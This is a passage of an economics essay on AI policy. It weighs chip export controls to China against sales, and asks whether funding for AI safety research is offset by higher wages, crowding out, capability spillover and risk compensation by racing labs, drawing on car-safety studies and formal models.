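Defenders reply that shortages of memory and advanced machinery limit Huawei's output. It can probably sell every chip it makes, so a larger home market raises its profits but increases its output only slowly. Chips that Nvidia sells to China therefore displace few of Huawei's and add almost one for one to China's total. CFR's *China's AI Chip Deficit* estimates that three million H200s, sold in 2026, would give China more computing power than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029 at the earliest. An H200 has about the arithmetic speed of an H100, so that sale would roughly double China's present stock.

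Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* (December 2026) quantified the choice using scenarios that compare the computing power installed in the United States with all the computing power available to Chinese companies, including what they rent. In the first, President Trump makes a deal that lets Chinese companies rent from large American cloud providers. In the second, the United States stops smuggling, restricts remote access and withdraws the H200 licences.

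| Scenario | Gap in 2027 | Gap in 2030 if Chinese chipmaking grows slowly | Gap in 2030 if it grows fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| A deal with China | 7 times | 5 times | 3 times |
| Strict enforcement | 12 times | 17 times | 5 times |

Suppose Huang is completely right that strict controls would make Chinese chipmaking grow fast and a deal would keep it slow. The table then shows a fivefold gap in 2030 under either policy, with a wider gap in the earlier years under strict enforcement. On these numbers, the case for selling has to rest on what happens after 2030, or on the money and influence the sales bring in.

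A wide gap in computing may delay the trailing country by only about a year. If developers' effective computing (chips multiplied by efficiency) grows tenfold a year in both countries, a country with a seventh of the other's computing reaches each level about 10 months late, and one with a twelfth about 13 months late. Rhodium Group estimates that the gap in 2027 will be 6 times under current policy and 12 times under strict enforcement, a difference that adds less than four months. If effective computing grew only fourfold a year, the same change would add six months. Distillation could shorten either delay.

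Rhodium Group traces the disagreement over whether gaining a few months is worthwhile to recursive self-improvement, the use of AI to build better AI. If it soon gives the leader a decisive advantage, as Anthropic and many supporters of the controls believe, a short delay at the right moment could matter more than anything that happens in 2032. If its effects arrive gradually, as Huang believed, the United States would give up sales and long-term influence for a brief head start. Rhodium Group thinks a muddled course between the two scenarios is most likely, in which China keeps working towards self-reliance and the United States commits to neither scenario in its policy.

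### What would settle it

The best single measure of substitution is how much computing power Huawei produces without foreign memory or processors. Epoch AI forecasts that this will be around 1% of Nvidia's output through 2028. If it reaches 5% or 10% by then, scarcity will have produced a substitute much faster than the defenders expect. Huawei's total sales are a poor measure because they include chips made with stockpiled and smuggled parts.

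The November rule offers an earlier test. If BIS enforces it, Chinese developers will lose much of their largest source of computing, rented American chips, in 2027. Longer gaps between releases, like those Moonshot expects, would show that they had depended on American chips. If they kept up with American models without access to the rented chips, and neither distillation nor more smuggling explained it, that would show the critics are right that the chip shortage no longer limits them.

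Neither result would show that the controls caused China's progress in chipmaking, since the Chinese government is funding it in any case. To find out whether they did, we would need to see what happens when American chips are on offer. If Chinese companies buy H200s freely and order fewer chips from Huawei, sales preserve China's dependence on American chips, as Huang said. Sales don't preserve that dependence if the Chinese government keeps limiting imports to protect Huawei, as it did with the H20.

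## Whether money for safety research adds to the total

Export controls withhold something that developers need. A government or charity can also try to steer AI by paying for more safety research, such as testing models for dangerous abilities, working out how they function inside, and training them to behave as people intend. A grant can add less research than it seems to pay for because:

- researchers' pay rises, so the same money buys less work
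- the grant replaces money that a company or another funder would have spent
- the researchers it hires leave work that was just as useful.

These losses multiply. Suppose a funder gives $10 million and a quarter of it goes into higher pay, leaving $7.5 million for additional work. If someone else would have paid for two fifths of that work anyway, the grant adds $4.5 million. If a third of the people it hires also leave equally useful jobs, it adds $3 million, an offset rate of 70%.

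### Higher pay for the same researchers

Salaries make up most research spending, and training a physicist takes years. If a government suddenly spends more, employers compete for existing researchers. Suppose research spending goes entirely on salaries and rises by 20%. If the supply of researchers has an elasticity of 0.2, their pay rises by 16% and their number by only 3%. With an elasticity of 1, both rise by about 9.5%.

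In *Does Government R&D Policy Mainly Benefit Scientists and Engineers?* (1998), Goolsbee looked for this effect in American survey data on wages. He found that government research spending raised scientists' pay significantly, especially in fields close to defence, such as physics and aeronautical engineering. According to Forbes ASAP's *Rerouting the Pork Barrel* (1999), the data covered 1968 to 1994, and mining and civil engineers, who did little defence work, got no such rise. This makes it less likely that pay was simply rising for all engineers.

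Goolsbee concludes that the usual estimates of how well research policy works may be 30–50% too high. If so, between 23% and 33% of the apparent increase in research was only higher pay. Companies without government contracts had to pay the higher wages too, so they could afford less research.

The loss should shrink over time, because better pay attracts students to science. According to Forbes ASAP, Goolsbee accepts this but thinks raising everyone's salary is a roundabout way to attract them.

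### Public money that attracts private money

A public contract can also lead a company to spend more of its own money, for example by paying for a laboratory that the company then uses for other products. *The Intellectual Spoils of War?* (Moretti, Steinwender and Van Reenen, 2019) studied industries across the rich countries of the OECD and individual firms in France.

Governments may give more research money to industries that are about to grow anyway, which would make the money look more effective than it is. Moretti and colleagues therefore used predicted changes in defence research budgets, which depend more on military priorities than on an industry's commercial prospects. They found that when government-funded research in an industry or firm rose by 10%, privately funded research rose by 5–6%.

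To turn this into an offset rate, we need to know how much each side was spending. If the government and companies each spend 100, a 10% increase in public money adds 10 and draws in another 5 to 6 from companies, so the offset rate is −50% to −60%. If companies spend twice as much as the government, the same percentages give −100% to −120%.

These results conflict with Goolsbee's less than they seem to. Private research spending includes salaries, so some of the 5–6% could be higher pay. It can't be all of it, because Moretti and colleagues also found that the extra private research made firms more productive. In addition, they measure what happens in the industries and firms that get the money, while the crowding out Goolsbee describes happens at firms that don't.

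Private research in the same industry went up in other countries too. Wilson found the opposite for American states, where one state's tax credit mostly drew research away from others. A tax credit gives companies a reason to move research they already do, whereas defence contracts pay for new work that foreign firms may have to respond to or may be able to learn from.

There is less evidence on public support for AI research. Liu, Moshirian and colleagues, in *Innovation Policies and Inventors' Productivity*, compared AI inventors in countries with and without national AI policies. After a policy began, the share of unusually novel patents rose by 2.8 percentage points, while patents per inventor fell by 9% relative to the comparison countries. That suggests public programmes can change what inventors work on, but the study doesn't measure whether the programmes replaced private money.

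### What it costs to change a researcher's topic

The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) mostly funds ideas that scientists propose themselves. It also runs competitions on narrow topics, such as brain tumours in children, each with about $2–3 million set aside. *The Elasticity of Science* (Myers, 2020) uses scientists' decisions about whether to enter these competitions to estimate what it takes to get them to change the direction of their research.

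*Scientist Led or Mission Oriented* (Myers, 2019) estimates that a scientist would need to expect roughly $4 million in research funding to change topic by 30%. Changes of that size are common in the data, but $4 million is much more than any ordinary NIH grant provides.

For a scientist who has just tested a Zika vaccine on monkeys, a dengue vaccine trial in monkeys would be a close next project, while a vaccine against the monkey relative of HIV would be about as different as the average new NIH proposal. Myers calculates that expected funding would have to be four times as large to make the average project as attractive as the close one. *Nudging science in new directions* (American Economic Association, 2020) reports that being in the top 1% for similarity to past work has about 100 times the effect of being at the 80th percentile.

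Myers estimated the grants' effects by comparing scientists whose proposals were equally good but who had different chances of winning because of unrelated limits on NIH budgets. Winners published more, and their papers were closer to the topic the NIH had chosen, but both effects faded after four to five years. The competitions also seem to attract more productive scientists, which Myers finds may more than make up for the extra cost of targeting.

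For AI safety, this suggests that grants will mostly attract people who already work on something similar. They can start quickly, but much of their earlier work was probably useful for safety too, so the grant adds less safety research than it pays for. In the worst case, they only describe the same project differently. Funders could avoid this by supporting doctoral students, who haven't yet spent years on another topic, though the results would take longer.

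### What is known about AI safety funding

Anthropic estimates that about 6% of its research compute went to safety in one week of 2026. Gan (2026) notes in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* that the estimate relies on best-effort labels. Anthropic spent $5.56 billion on compute and infrastructure in the second quarter of 2026. If half of that went to research and the 6% was typical, its safety compute cost about $170 million in those three months.

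Individual grant programmes have been smaller. In 2025 the charity Open Philanthropy offered about $40 million for technical safety research, and Britain's AI Security Institute started a £15 million programme called the Alignment Project. Stephen McAleese estimated that about 1,100 people worked full-time on AI safety that year, roughly 600 of them on technical research.

With so few people, a large grant could easily push up pay. Hiring 60 more technical researchers would increase the total by 10%, and if supply had an elasticity of 0.2, pay would have to rise by about 61%. The real elasticity is probably higher, because safety teams can recruit from the much larger number of people who work on other kinds of AI, but those people are expensive. Liu and colleagues mention reports that Meta offered packages of up to $100 million in 2025 to attract researchers from competitors. Such offers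 are rare, but a charity may be bidding against them.

The effect also depends on where the new recruits come from. Someone who leaves a university safety group to join a charity adds little, while a recruit from a capability team adds safety work and may slow that team down, at least until the company replaces them.

It is hard to tell whether outside money has replaced the labs' own safety spending or increased it. Researchers would need to know what each lab spent on safety over several years, because an estimate for one week can't show a trend. Anthropic's registration statement, which Gan quotes, describes its compute as a single pool that it assesses "on a total basis rather than by individual workload".

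Lab spending also changes for reasons unrelated to grants. In 2023 OpenAI promised that over four years it would put 20% of the compute it had secured by then into research on controlling AI much smarter than people. It dissolved the team doing this research less than a year later. A researcher who saw grants rise as OpenAI's effort fell could wrongly conclude that one had caused the other.

Theory suggests that outside funding is most likely to replace companies' own spending where safety is already profitable. A travel agency whose chatbot gives customers bad legal advice loses business, so it will pay for a more reliable one. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models a company that provides an AI model to several competing firms. The firms have good reason to invest in safety, but the provider may invest too little because it isn't fully paid for the benefits.

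In this model, a firm's protection depends on its own safety data plus what the provider has already done. If an outsider pays the provider to do more, each firm can collect less data and end up with the same protection. As long as fees don't change and firms still collect some data of their own, they cut back enough to fully offset the provider's extra work.

Tsoy's model covers everyday errors but not catastrophes. A lab would bear only a small part of the harm from a catastrophe, so it has less reason to pay to prevent one, and a grant would have less of the lab's own spending to replace. Under the neutrality theorem, the lab would still cut its spending somewhat in response to a grant if its leaders care about the total amount of safety research, whoever funds it. Outside money can also draw in company money. Anthropic and Amazon's cloud business were among the backers of the Alignment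 Project, although they might have spent the same amount on safety without it.

### Cheaper compute in a race between developers

A funder can also support safety by giving a careful lab cheap compute. Whether this helps depends on how the lab and its rivals use their compute, because the same chips can make a model safer or more capable. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, model this choice. Each developer buys compute and uses an amount Xp for performance and Xs for safety:

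performance p = B × Xp^β

safety s = A × Xs^α × p^(−θ).

A and B measure how productive the developer is at each kind of work, and α and β measure how strongly extra compute improves the result. The most important number is θ, the percentage by which safety falls when performance rises by 1%. If θ is zero, a more capable model is no harder to make safe.

A developer's chance of winning the race is its share of total performance. Its safety, s, is the odds that it doesn't cause a disaster, so s = 4 means odds of 4 to 1, or an 80% chance. In the main version of the model, any developer can cause a disaster, so two developers with s = 4 have a 64% chance of avoiding one. The winner gets a fixed prize unless there is a disaster, in which case everyone suffers a loss.

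If a developer doubles both uses of compute, s is multiplied by 2^(α − θβ). With α = β = 0.5, its safety odds improve by 19% if θ is 0.5, stay the same if θ is 1, and fall by 29% if θ is 2. This explains the model's first result. When developers are identical, a higher compute price makes them all buy less, and safety improves only if θ is greater than α/β, which is 1 in this example.

A tax on compute could therefore make AI safer or more dangerous, and a general subsidy would have the opposite effect. Nobody has measured θ well for frontier models, and it could even be negative for some products, since few people would buy a self-driving car that performed well but often crashed.

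A subsidy for one lab also changes the race. The table, with A = 4, B = 1 and θ = 2, shows how a small subsidy can do harm even though a very large one helps. The amounts of compute are made up to illustrate the mechanism and are not solutions of the model.

| Subsidy to the careful lab | Careful lab's compute (safety, performance) | Rival's compute (safety, performance) | Chance of no disaster |
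|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 64% |
| Small | 1.5, 1.5 | 0.9, 1.1 | 59% |
| Very large | 100, 4 | 0.1, 0.1 | 84% |

With the small subsidy, the careful lab does more safety work, but its model also becomes more capable and therefore harder to make safe. Its rival moves compute from safety to performance to keep up. With the very large subsidy, the rival has little hope of winning and mostly gives up, so the careful lab can stop worrying about the race and use its cheap compute for safety.

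Jensen and colleagues find that a large enough subsidy to a single lab can bring the chance of disaster arbitrarily close to zero. But this result assumes that the prize is fixed. If the lab also gains from making its model more capable after its rival has dropped out, it may continue to put performance first.

The result also depends on why a lab is careful. Suppose one lab thinks safety is hard to achieve while its rival thinks it is easy, and only the winner can cause a disaster. Subsidising the worried lab is better than subsidising its rival if the two disagree strongly enough, but it can be worse if they disagree less.

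If one lab is more careful because it would lose more in a disaster, it is often better to subsidise the less careful lab. That lab cuts more corners when it is behind, so a lead reduces the pressure to do so, while the careful lab won't sacrifice as much safety to catch up.

Jensen and colleagues reached these conclusions by solving the model on a computer for many combinations of values, and did not prove that the conclusions always hold. They are still a good reason for a funder to ask what a lab's competitors will do before giving the lab cheap compute. The model doesn't cover money that a lab can use only for safety. Jensen and colleagues suggest studying contracts in which a lab gets a discount in return for a promised level of safety.

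### When safety work also makes models more capable

Research meant to make AI safer can also make it more capable, an effect called capability spillover. The usual example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. Safety researchers helped develop it to make models do what people wanted, but it also made chatbots much more useful and easier to sell.

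Suppose, in the same equations, that a research project doubles A, which by itself would double the safety odds, but also raises B by 20%. If developers use the same compute as before and θ is 2, the odds improve by only 39%, an offset rate of 61%. If θ is 4, the odds fall by about 4%, so the project backfires.

Spillover also makes a grant more likely to replace a lab's own money, since a lab has a commercial reason to pay for research that improves its products. A funder who wants to add to the total should therefore look for useful work that doesn't help to sell a model. But it may be harder to get labs to adopt such work, whereas a method that makes a model both safer and better will spread without a subsidy.

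### Whether customers or capability research should give up the compute

A government could also require labs to use more of their compute for safety. Labs would have to take that compute from their customers or from capability research, and only the second choice slows AI development. Gan compares the two choices in a model of a single lab during a period of very fast progress.

The numbers describe a scenario and are not forecasts. They start from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, in which AI goes from automating coding to outperforming top experts in 18 months, and there is a 75% chance that people lose control of it. Gan assumes that the lab uses 50% of its compute for capability research, 5% for safety and 45% for customers, and that its total compute doubles every six months.

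Safety research has diminishing returns in this model, and half of what the lab normally learns about safety needs no dedicated compute. Nearly tripling the safety share, from 5% to 14.8%, therefore speeds up learning by only 36%. Even so, the chance of catastrophe falls by 17 percentage points.

| Rule | Research | Safety | Customers | Chance of catastrophe | Longest delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
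| No change | 50% | 5% | 45% | 75% | None |
| Customers give up compute | 50% | 14.8% | 35.2% | 57.7% | None |
| Customers give up compute, mostly early on | 50% | Over a third at first, then falling to 5% | The rest | 51% | None |
| Research gives up compute | 40.7% | 14.3% | 45% | 54.8% | 1.2 months |

Over the 18 months, each of the last three rules takes about two months' worth of normal service from customers. (The last row assumes that customers can't use more than 45% of the compute, even after the research is finished.) Early safety work reduces risk more for the same loss of service because it reduces every later danger and because customers have less compute to lose at the start. If the chance of catastrophe is 25% instead of 75%, early safety work reduces it to 14%.

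Each unit of safety compute reduces the danger by 25% more when it is taken from research rather than from customers, because slower progress gives safety researchers more time before each new level of capability. But customers also have to wait longer for better models, and for the compute that becomes available once the research is finished.

The better source therefore depends on how much of that compute customers could use. In the main scenario, customers should give up compute if they could still use more than 63.5% of the total afterwards. If they could use less, research should give up some too.

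This threshold depends heavily on the assumptions. If customers lose interest in extra service more quickly than Gan's main scenario assumes, the compute should come from research, no matter how much customers could use later. If they lose interest more slowly, it should come from customers, even if they could never use more than they do now. The answer also changes if research takes more than 64% of a lab's compute, because each percentage point taken from research then causes less delay.

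Anthropic may be above that level. Paying customers accounted for at most 27% of its compute spending in the first half of 2026, which leaves at least 73% for everything else. Gan therefore favors taking extra safety compute from capability research. But "everything else" includes free users and Anthropic's own use of its models, so research alone could be below 64%.

Spillover makes such a rule harder to set in advance. Gan tests 13 assumptions about how safety research might work. In the ten without spillover, the chance of catastrophe is at most 0.15 percentage points higher under a regulator who has to fix the shares beforehand than under one who knows which assumption is true. With spillover, the gap can reach 5.9 points if customers can use all the compute that becomes available. Capability then arrives sooner, so customers lose less under the rule than expected, and a regulator who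 had known this could have required more safety work.

The model leaves out what other labs do. If one lab serves fewer customers, some of them will go to its competitors, which can spend the extra revenue on capability research. A rule for every lab would prevent much of this, but regulators would have to check how each lab divides its compute and make sure it doesn't relabel capability work as safety. Six AI and chip companies joined the White House Accord on Super Intelligence in September 2026, but according to Gan, it doesn't set an amount of compute for safety research or specify which other uses of compute should be cut to provide it.

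## Whether safer systems lead developers to take greater risks

If a grant does increase total safety research and labs use the results, they may release more capable systems, or release them sooner, because the danger seems smaller. This is called risk compensation, and most of the evidence on it comes from research on car safety.

### Peltzman and his critics

Econlib's *What the Peltzman Effect Is and Isn't* recounts that in the mid to late 1960s the United States required carmakers to install seat belts, padded instrument panels, dual braking systems, energy-absorbing steering columns and penetration-resistant windscreens. Engineering studies implied that road deaths would have been 20% higher without such devices. In a year with 50,000 deaths, that would mean 10,000 lives saved.

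In *The Effects of Automobile Safety Regulation* (1975), Peltzman estimated how many people would have died without the regulations and compared that number with actual deaths. He found almost no difference, so the offset rate was close to 100%. The regulations saved some people inside cars, but there were more accidents and more pedestrians died. He argued that drivers weigh the danger of an accident against the benefit of arriving sooner, so they drive faster or take less care when accidents become less harmful.

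The statistics behind this result have not held up well. *Critique of Sam Peltzman's Study* reconstructed his equations for deaths over time and found them too unstable for prediction. Garbacz (1985), in *A Note On Peltzman's Theory Of Offsetting Consumer Behavior*, re-estimated the model with richer data and found little or no offset. Crandall and Graham (1984), in *Automobile safety regulation and offsetting behaviour*, found some offset, but the direct effect of the safety devices was much larger. Chirinko and Harper (1993), in *Buckle up or slow down?*, estimated an important offset, though imprecisely.

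Peltzman now calls his study "a primitive piece of work". In Chicago Booth Review's *Sam Peltzman Thinks You Should Belt Up*, he says that his critics accept the basic theory and that the continuing debate is about how large the response is in specific cases.

### Seat belts and pedestrians

Seat-belt laws allow a cleaner test because a belt protects only the person wearing it. If belts make drivers careless, more pedestrians and cyclists should die. *The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior* (Cohen and Einav, 2003) looked for this in American data from 1983 to 1997. Nearly every state adopted a belt law in those years, but at different times.

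Cohen and Einav used only the changes in belt use that came from the laws, and found no link between belt use and deaths among people outside cars. Deaths inside cars fell by about 0.13% for every 1% rise in belt use. They isolated the changes due to the laws because people are more likely to buckle up where driving is dangerous. This can make a simple comparison seem to support Peltzman, since places with more belt use had more deaths outside cars.

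The estimate for people outside cars has a wide margin of error. At the top of its 95% range, a 1% rise in belt use would add about 10 deaths a year to the roughly 5,000 among pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists. The same rise would prevent about 45 of the 35,000 deaths inside cars, so the extra deaths would cancel only about a fifth of the lives saved.

Anderson, Liang and Sabia (2022), in *Mandatory Seatbelt Laws and Traffic Fatalities*, repeated the study with data up to 2019. Laws that let police stop drivers just for not wearing a belt reduced deaths inside cars by 5–9%, again with little sign of more deaths outside. But when the researchers gave populous states more weight, three of four versions of the analysis showed more deaths outside cars after a state moved to this stricter enforcement.

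Counting pedestrian deaths can miss part of the offset, because someone who speeds on an empty motorway mainly endangers people in cars. Seat belts do save fewer lives than the government expected. It predicted that raising belt use from 68% to 90% would save 5,536 lives a year, while Cohen and Einav estimate 1,500–3,000. They attribute the difference mainly to the government's method, which relied on belt use among drivers in fatal accidents. The offset rate would be 46–73% only if riskier driving explained the whole difference.

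Maheshri and Winston (2026), in *Methodological Shortcomings and Opportunities in Automobile Safety Research*, give riskier driving a larger role. They report that crash tests and studies of police reports find that seat belts reduce deaths by 40–60%, while studies of whole states find a reduction of about 10%. Crash tests don't measure how people drive when they feel safe. Police reports leave out drivers who avoided a crash, and careful drivers are more likely to wear belts. They also note that belt use rose from about 70% to 92% between 2000 and 2023, while deaths fell by only 2%. But smartphones spread during the same years, so distraction may have hidden some of the benefit.

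Results differ for other safety devices. *An Exploration of the Offset Hypothesis Using Disaggregate Data* (Winston, Maheshri and Mannering, 2006) found that riskier driving appeared to cancel the benefit of early airbags and antilock brakes. But *AI at the Wheel* (Maheshri, Winston and Wu, 2026) found that driver-assistance systems reduce a motorist's risk of an accident by 11–14%, and of a fatal single-vehicle accident by about a third. These results come from real driving in Texas, so they already include any change in how people drive.

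### Racing drivers

Motor racing makes it easier to see how drivers respond to safer cars, because researchers can follow the same people on the same tracks. Sobel and Nesbit (2007), in *Automobile Safety Regulation and the Incentive to Drive Recklessly*, did this for NASCAR, the American stock-car series. According to a passage quoted in *Safer Cars and NASCAR* (2010), drivers became more reckless, but total injuries still fell. Pope and Tollison (2010), in *Rubbin' Is Racin'*, found that a major NASCAR safety rule led to more accidents and put spectators and pit crews at greater risk. For Formula One, *Estimating the Offsetting Effects of Driver Behavior in Response to Safety Regulation* estimates that safety changes between 1963 and 1973 left the number of driver casualties unchanged on average, which suggests that riskier driving fully offset the safety gains.

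On balance, the evidence is now against Peltzman's conclusion that ordinary drivers offset nearly all the benefit of safer cars. They probably undo part of it, and a fairly small part in the case of seat belts. Racing drivers undo more, probably because they have more to gain. A little extra speed can win a race, but it saves a commuter only a minute or two. AI labs may be more like racing drivers in this respect.

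### When one lab decides how far to go

The economist Philip Trammell has shown with a simple model that a lab can undo more than the whole benefit of safety work, even if it understands the risks perfectly and has no rivals. Let C be the capability of the system the lab releases, measured by how much the lab gains if nothing goes wrong. Let S be the amount of safety work that other people have done. (The lab does none itself, which leaves out the crowding out of its own safety spending.) The chance of avoiding a catastrophe, or survival for short, is

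survival = e^(−C/S).

If there is a catastrophe, the lab gets 0. Otherwise it gets C + k, where k is how much better life without the AI system would be than a catastrophe. The lab therefore chooses C to maximise

(C + k) × e^(−C/S).

A small increase in C raises the lab's payoff after survival at a proportional rate of 1/(C + k), and reduces the chance of survival at a proportional rate of 1/S. The lab stops where the two are equal, at C = S − k. If S is below k, it releases nothing. Putting this choice of C back into the survival formula gives

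survival = e^(−1 + k/S)

once S exceeds k. When k is positive, survival falls as S rises. The table uses k = 1, and the last two columns add an upper limit of 2 on capability.

| Safety work (S) | Capability, no limit | Survival | Capability, limit of 2 | Survival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 100% | 0 | 100% |
| 2 | 1 | 61% | 1 | 61% |
| 3 | 2 | 51% | 2 | 51% |
| 4 | 3 | 47% | 2 | 61% |
| 10 | 9 | 41% | 2 | 82% |

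Suppose safety work doubles from 2 to 4. If the lab kept C at 1, survival would rise from 61% to 78%. Without a limit on C, the lab raises it to 3, and survival falls to 47%. The direct effect is a gain of 17 percentage points, and the lab's response takes away 31, so the offset rate is about 178%. The lab's choice is reasonable by its own standards, since its expected payoff rises from 1.2 to 1.9.

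This works like the rebound effect for air conditioners. Safety work lets the lab have more capability at the same risk, twice as much if S doubles. The lab responds by building more capability, and if k is positive it builds so much that it ends up with less safety.

k measures what the lab would give up by risking a catastrophe. If k is zero, the survival rate is 37% no matter how much safety work is done, so the offset is exactly 100%. A lab with a higher k is safer at any given S, but its caution can also fall further. As S grows, its survival rate falls towards 37% without ever reaching it.

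### Why a limit on capability matters

With the limit of 2, survival falls at first and then recovers. Until S reaches 3, fear of a catastrophe limits what the lab releases, so safety work leads it to release more capable systems. After that, the lab has nothing more capable to release, and further safety work reduces the risk with no offset.

Aviation went through something similar. If planes were still as dangerous as the earliest ones, almost nobody would fly, so few people would die in crashes. Early improvements led many more people to fly. But airlines today have little to gain from flying recklessly, so later improvements have mostly made each flight safer.

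For an AI lab, the limit could be the best model it has trained or the most capable one customers will pay for. A lab that releases its best model as soon as training ends is already at its limit, so safety work on that model is a clear gain. A lab that withholds finished models because it fears what they might do is below its limit, and could respond to better safety methods by releasing those models.

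Technical progress also raises the limit. With S at 4, raising the limit from 2 to 3 reduces survival from 61% to 47%. A lab may therefore show no sign of risk compensation for years, then start compensating when it develops something both very profitable and very dangerous.

A government can also set a limit. If a law holds C at 1, doubling safety work from 2 to 4 has its full effect, and survival rises to 78%. Safety research and limits on capability can therefore make each other more useful. But a legal limit only works if officials can measure capability, which is hard using training compute alone.

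### Safety work that causes less offset

Some kinds of safety work give a lab no reason to change what it releases. Suppose the lab also faces a 20% chance of catastrophe from a model it has already released. Halving that risk multiplies the payoff from every choice of C by the same factor, so the best choice of C doesn't change. With S at 2, the total chance of survival rises from 49% to 55%, and the lab offsets none of the gain.

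By contrast, the offset is large for safety work that matters most at high levels of capability, because such work makes the most ambitious release more attractive. A method that secures today's models but would clearly fail on much stronger ones should lead to a smaller offset. It might also be less useful in the long run, since people will eventually need methods that work on the stronger models.

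Overestimating safety can do more harm than compensating for it accurately. If the lab thinks S is 4 when it is really 2, it releases a system with C = 3, and survival is only 22%. A test that corrects the mistake brings C back down to 1 and survival up to 61%, without making the technology safer. Underestimating safety has the opposite effect, because a lab can't compensate for an improvement it doesn't know about.

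### When rivals are holding back

Competition changes what a lab or country gains from taking a risk. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe model two states that can deploy a technology before they have learned how to minimise its dangers. If the states are only moderately hostile, or the lagging state is not very capable, the lagging state waits until it catches up before using the risky technology. If they are very hostile and the lagging state is close behind, it may risk using an unsafe system to gain an advantage.

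They find that when competitors are not yet deploying the riskiest technologies, risk compensation weakens or reverses the benefit of making those technologies safer. An example with invented numbers shows how this can happen. Two states can each deploy a system that has a 40% chance of causing a disaster, which would do 100 units of harm to each state. A state gains 20 units by deploying. Neither deploys, because the expected harm of 40 is larger than the gain. Safety research then reduces each system's risk to 10%. Both states now deploy, and the chance of at least one disaster rises from zero to 19%.

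If the states were more hostile and the advantage was worth 50, both would have deployed the system at a risk of 40%. The chance of disaster would have been 64%, and the same research would have reduced it to 19%. Whether safety work helps therefore depends on whether rivals would have deployed without it. The same condition applies in the model with one lab, but competition can make rivals deploy at a higher level of danger.

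### Gan's model of three racing labs

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) applies risk compensation to the speed of research. Its main scenario comes from Gan's single-lab model, with 18 months of very fast progress, a 75% chance of catastrophe, and 50% of compute going to capability research and 5% to safety. Here, three labs each choose a constant share of compute for capability research. Gan sets the safety share, and the remaining compute serves customers.

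Having a capable model in use carries some danger each month, and each step of training a stronger one adds more. Safety knowledge reduces both. At the normal pace of safety research, a year's work removes about 64% of the danger at every later level of capability. Delay therefore gives researchers more time to reduce the danger, but it also adds months in which existing models could cause harm.

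A catastrophe at one lab destroys the value of all three, but each lab considers only a third of the danger its speed adds. The labs also compete for a commercial prize worth half the value at stake. A lab that arrives a year before its two rivals, which arrive together, has a 55% chance of winning the prize, compared with 33% if all three arrive together.

The 75% chance of catastrophe is the top of Gan's assumed range, which starts at 25%. Gan also assumes the 50% research share, setting the strength of the contest so that the labs choose that share. The model is therefore more useful for studying how labs might respond to a change than for explaining why they race at that speed.

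If safety research makes later models less dangerous, a month's delay reduces risk by less. Competition is as strong as before, so the labs speed up. In the next table, the risk at an unchanged pace is the risk if research stayed at 50% of compute. Gan doesn't give this risk for the two higher safety shares, but it follows from the model's equations.

| Change for all three labs | Research share afterwards | Risk at an unchanged pace | Risk after labs respond | Offset rate |
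|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety share rises to 10% | 58.9% | 65% | 67.5% | 25% |
| Safety share rises to 25% | 75% | 46% | 53.6% | 26% |
| Safety research 25% more productive | 61.3% | 63% | 66.1% | 26% |
| Safety research 50% more productive | 78.1% | 51.1% | 59.1% | 34% |
| Safety research twice as productive | 95% | 31.6% | 44% | 29% |

About a quarter to a third of the benefit of safety work is lost, so it still reduces risk considerably. The offset is smaller than in the model with one lab, partly because the labs all reach the same final level of capability however fast their research goes. Extra compute gets them there only a little sooner. Raising the research share from 50% to 75% shortens the 18 months by about two months.

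The labs also have no compute left for customers when safety takes 25% and research takes 75%. The model's labs accept this because customer revenue doesn't enter their payoffs. Real labs need that revenue, so they would probably speed up less. On the other hand, Gan doesn't let labs reduce their own safety work, which real labs could do if regulators couldn't check it.

Labs can also speed up when safety research becomes less productive. If it is a quarter less productive than in the main scenario, they put 95% of their compute into capability research and the risk rises to 89%. They would then learn too little about safety from delaying to justify the commercial cost.

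For the White House accord, Gan's results imply that safety audits could reduce risk, but each lab would still have as much to gain from speed as before. If a common rule also limited research, a 25% safety share would reduce the risk to 4.1% instead of 53.6%.

### Evidence from AI releases

Nobody seems to have measured whether a safety method led an AI lab to release a more capable model sooner. Risk compensation of this kind can happen only if safety concerns hold models back, and a few well-known releases show that they can.

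In February 2019 OpenAI withheld the largest version of its language model GPT-2 because it feared that people would misuse it. It released that version in November, after reporting no strong evidence that people had misused the smaller ones. The lab relaxed mainly because it had learned more about the risk, which now seemed smaller, and not because GPT-2 had become safer.

OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it in March 2023, after what it described as six months of work to make the model safer. Better safety methods might have shortened the wait, but the company was also preparing a product during those months, so it may not have released the model much earlier.

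Reinforcement learning from human feedback may have had a larger effect. Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay within a day of its release in 2016, after users got it to produce racist messages. In November 2022 Meta took down the public demonstration of Galactica, a language model for science, after three days of criticism. Two weeks later OpenAI released ChatGPT, which it had trained with human feedback, and kept it online. This training probably made OpenAI more willing to offer a chatbot to the public. But it also made the chatbot more useful, so we can't tell from the timing how much of that willingness was due to risk compensation.

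Some labs explicitly tie the release of more capable models to stronger safeguards. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it added stricter safeguards because it could not rule out that the model would help people make biological weapons. Its policy required such safeguards before it could release a model with that ability. Under such a policy, better safeguards allow more capable releases by design. The public ends up at greater risk if the extra capability adds more danger than the safeguards remove.

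These cases don't show what the labs would have done without the safety work. Competitive pressure might have led them to release the models anyway, in which case the safety work caused no offset.

### How to measure the response

Labs could start by recording when each model finished training, when it passed its safety tests, when they released it, and what they were waiting for in between. If a new safety method shortened the delay for models waiting for safety approval, but not for models waiting for chips or product work, that would be good evidence that the method brought releases forward.

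Researchers could also copy Cohen and Einav's test by looking at harms the new method can't prevent. A filter for questions about biological weapons doesn't stop cyberattacks. If labs respond to better filters by releasing stronger models, cyberattacks that use those models should increase. The researchers would have to allow for growth in the number of users, just as traffic researchers count deaths per mile.

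Lists of AI incidents have the same weakness that Maheshri and Winston find in police reports. The lists include models that caused trouble but omit those that labs decided to hold back. To study how safety methods affect those decisions, researchers would need confidential records of models that labs delayed, restricted or never released.

Comparing labs that adopt a safety method with labs that don't would miss part of the method's effect on risk-taking, because labs quickly copy each other's published methods and may release models sooner when a rival does.

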